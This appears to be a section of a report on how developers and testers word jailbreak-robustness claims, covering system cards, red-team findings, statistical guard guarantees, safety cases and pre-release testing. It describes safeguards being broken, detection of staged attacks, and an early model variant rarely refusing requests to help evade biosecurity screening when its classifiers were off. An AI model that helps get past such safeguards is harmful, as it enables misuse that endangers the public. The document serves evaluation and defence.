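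Anthropic was more careful in the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, where it called breaking the cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". An estimate of the difficulty in hours would have made this claim much better, but the qualification in brackets mattered. When the US government restricted the model three days after its launch because of the Amazon researchers' findings, "not impossible" was still easy to defend, while "safe for general use" was in dispute.

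The September card for the next version is worded even better: "We have not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1." Anthropic reports the outcome of a search, names the version and does not rule out less serious jailbreaks. How reassuring this is depends on how hard people searched and who decides what counts as critical. In the card's summary, Anthropic also discloses that Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, gave undesirable responses to harmful single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

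Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) returned to broad language. It credits "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" with allowing the company to offer Fable to all users. An announcement has to be short, but "strong" could mean that an expert needs a day to break the safeguards or a year. Anthropic had been more specific when it restored access to Fable 5 in the summer, listing the harms its cyber classifiers should prevent and those they aren't meant to prevent. Such a list is more useful because outsiders can tell whether a reported jailbreak contradicts the company's claim or falls outside it.

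OpenAI's wording varies in a similar way. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's development, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests "on our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The phrase "our set" properly limits the result to one test. The share of requests that the newer model didn't refuse was 8.5%, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a big improvement on that test.

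How far the improvement generalizes depends on the size and origin of the prompt set. With 200 independent requests, the margin of error on the 91.5% would be about four percentage points, and with 2,000 it would be about one. If OpenAI had included prompts because they worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model would look worse than it would on new attacks. The figure also appears to cover only the model's own refusals. OpenAI runs separate classifiers, so the complete product may do better.

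In its safety overview, OpenAI made the broader claim that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol". It said it knew this from "offline tests" and from a programme in which internal and external testers look for jailbreaks and the company fixes them. The claim is probably true, given the large gap on the cyber test. But "significantly" could mean statistically significant or just a lot, and "jailbreaks" includes kinds that nobody tried. Fixing the jailbreaks that testers find makes a model safer, but showing that the model now resists them is only weak evidence that it resists the ones they missed.

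OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) labels its jailbreak tests more helpfully, as "static" and "multiturn". A reader who knows that static prompts aren't adapted to the defence will treat a good result on them with more caution. In the card's change log, OpenAI wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The sentence is about whether the model itself behaves as intended, but it would improve almost any report of jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the model's successor, also has a change log, and its section on threat modelling is a natural place to state assumptions about attackers.

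Government testers tend to publish narrower claims. When the UK AI Security Institute compared how long an expert needed to break two models, it named the type of misuse and described how each attack came about. Quoting only "40 times harder" leaves out both details. The institute's claim to have found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested needs fewer qualifications, because a working jailbreak proves that one exists.

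Vague reports of failure are no better than vague reports of success. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards*, summarizing the critics' case, states that the same institute "made jailbreak progress" on Fable 5 during the initial testing window. That could mean a nearly finished universal jailbreak or a few borderline answers, and the two would justify very different reactions.

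Outsiders can check much of this without running a model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a Norwegian research centre's review of how transparent and verifiable the Fable 5 card is, compared with four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. A review of this kind can show that a card gives a number without stating the judge or date, but it can't show that the number is wrong.

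### What researchers write about guarantees

Papers with theorems usually state their assumptions precisely, but often not in the abstract, which is the part most people read. In the abstract of the Conf-Guard paper, Zhang and colleagues write that their guarantee "formally ensures a user-specified percentage of attacks is successfully blocked". The abstract doesn't mention that the theorem requires the conversations to be exchangeable and the developer to choose the scoring method independently of them. A developer who tried five scoring methods on the calibration set and kept the best would violate the second condition, even if attackers never changed.

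The paper openly discusses exchangeability in a full paragraph. But the term "distribution-free", which also appears in the abstract, could easily mislead readers outside statistics into thinking that the guarantee still holds when the mix of attacks changes.

Jawad and colleagues are more careful in their abstract, where they say that their method kept to its limit "on heldout tests". In their introduction, they promise "statistically guaranteed risk control" for a general-purpose model and aim for the limit to hold for future inputs in deployment too. That requires a calibration sample from the deployment, and theirs came from benchmarks. They put the sampling assumption in a numbered statement before the theorem, and they give both the limit on missed attacks and the probability that the procedure fails. Under the theorem, the procedure also succeeds when it can't certify any prompt and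 abstains, so "valid with 90% probability" doesn't mean a 90% chance of getting a usable guard.

### Three claims rewritten

The restaurant chain's marketing department has written three claims. In each case the tests are perfectly good, and only the wording is wrong.

| Original claim | What the chain did | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 1% of jailbreaks work on our chatbot." | Tried ten published methods on thirty requests each, with no successes | "In our test of 3 March 2026, none of 300 single-message attempts got version 2.1 to reveal a secret. We used ten published methods, and two employees judged the responses. We did not test new methods or repeated attempts, and this is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed." |
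| "Our guard is mathematically guaranteed to stop 95% of attacks." | Set the guard's threshold with one conversation from each of 199 randomly chosen contractors | "If we chose another contractor in the same way, our guard would have at least a 95% chance of stopping that person's conversation before any secret appeared. The figure is an average over possible calibration sets. It covers one conversation, and we don't know how well it applies to the public." |
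| "Experts confirm that our chatbot can't be jailbroken." | Paid twelve testers for 40 hours each | "In May 2026, twelve experienced testers with customer accounts spent 480 hours looking for a method that would reveal at least three of four secrets in version 2.2. They found none, but four of them got the recipe. We will repeat the test after any change to the model or filter." |

The new versions are longer, and the last one includes the fact that the recipe got out. That makes the claim harder to market, but a reader who later sees the recipe online won't conclude that the whole claim was false.

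### Putting the assumption about attackers into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for systems such as nuclear plants. For jailbreaks, safety cases are useful mainly because they make the assumption about attackers an explicit step in the argument, so someone can be made responsible for checking it.

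*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer uses this estimate to model how much the extra effort deters misuse, and keeps updating the resulting risk estimate after release.

A much simpler version for the restaurant chain could look like this. Let $H$ be the hours that skilled attackers spend on the chatbot each month, $h$ the hours they need to find a universal jailbreak, $t$ the days the chain takes to block it, and $u$ the number of times a day that people use it in the meantime. Then

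$$\text{expected leaks per month}=\frac{H}{h}\times t\times u$$

In the chain, $h$ is 160, based on the 480 hours of testing. The other assumptions are that attackers spend 40 hours a month, that blocking a jailbreak takes two days, and that people will use each jailbreak ten times a day. The result is $40/160\times 2\times 10=5$ leaks a month.

If the chain can tolerate ten leaks a month, the argument holds as long as attackers spend no more than 80 hours a month and blocking takes no longer than it does now. If attackers stay at 40 hours, it holds as long as the chain blocks each jailbreak within four days. The chain can monitor both. At 40 hours, taking two weeks to block a jailbreak raises the estimate to 35 leaks, so in this example a faster response may be worth more than a somewhat stronger filter.

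Monitoring, like any record of attacks, will be incomplete because the chain will miss some. To estimate how many, it could hire contractors to attack the chatbot without warning the staff who monitor it. If the staff notice only 30 of 50 staged attacks, the chain should assume it also misses about 40% of real ones, or more if real attackers hide better than contractors. The 160-hour figure also needs regular retesting because attackers' tools improve.

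A safety case can give false confidence if its steps share a weakness. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of attacks and a separate filter misses 10%. Together they miss 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks beat both. A developer who relies on several safeguards therefore has to test them together as well as one by one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a long example of this kind of argument. Its section on misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developer didn't intend) contains eight numbered claims, a list of limitations and an appendix on monitoring. One claim is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so the list of dangers considered needs its own defence. Anthropic calls one danger "very unlikely" based on several arguments, some of which make it only "somewhat unlikely" on their own. Several modest arguments can add up to a strong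 one, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason.

OpenAI has also started to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a process in which a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The document also covers monitoring and incident response, which a safety case needs to keep its assumptions about attackers under review after release.

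### Are careful claims any use for decisions?

A robustness claim can be useful even when it needs a paragraph of qualifications, although an executive deciding whether to release a model may reasonably complain that the qualifications don't help and that "safe" or "not safe" would be much more convenient. One of the narrowest findings in this section led to a change in a model shortly before its release.

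SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates and settings of the tests that the biosecurity organisation ran for OpenAI. The testers got access on October 26 to several variants of the model with different safeguards. In one test, they asked for help with evading biosecurity screening. The model refused these requests throughout the assessment when all the production safeguards were on. But an early variant rarely refused them when OpenAI's separate biology classifiers were off, unlike earlier models tested in the same way.

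SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. The testers received the updated launch candidates on November 6 and delivered their final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

A general verdict on the product would probably have missed the problem, because the complete product passed. OpenAI learned what to fix from a narrower claim about one variant, one layer of safeguards and one set of requests. The later result was equally specific, which limits what it can support. A model that refuses every request in one test may still answer the same requests when someone disguises them, so the result was a good reason to prefer the updated variant, but not to turn off the classifiers.
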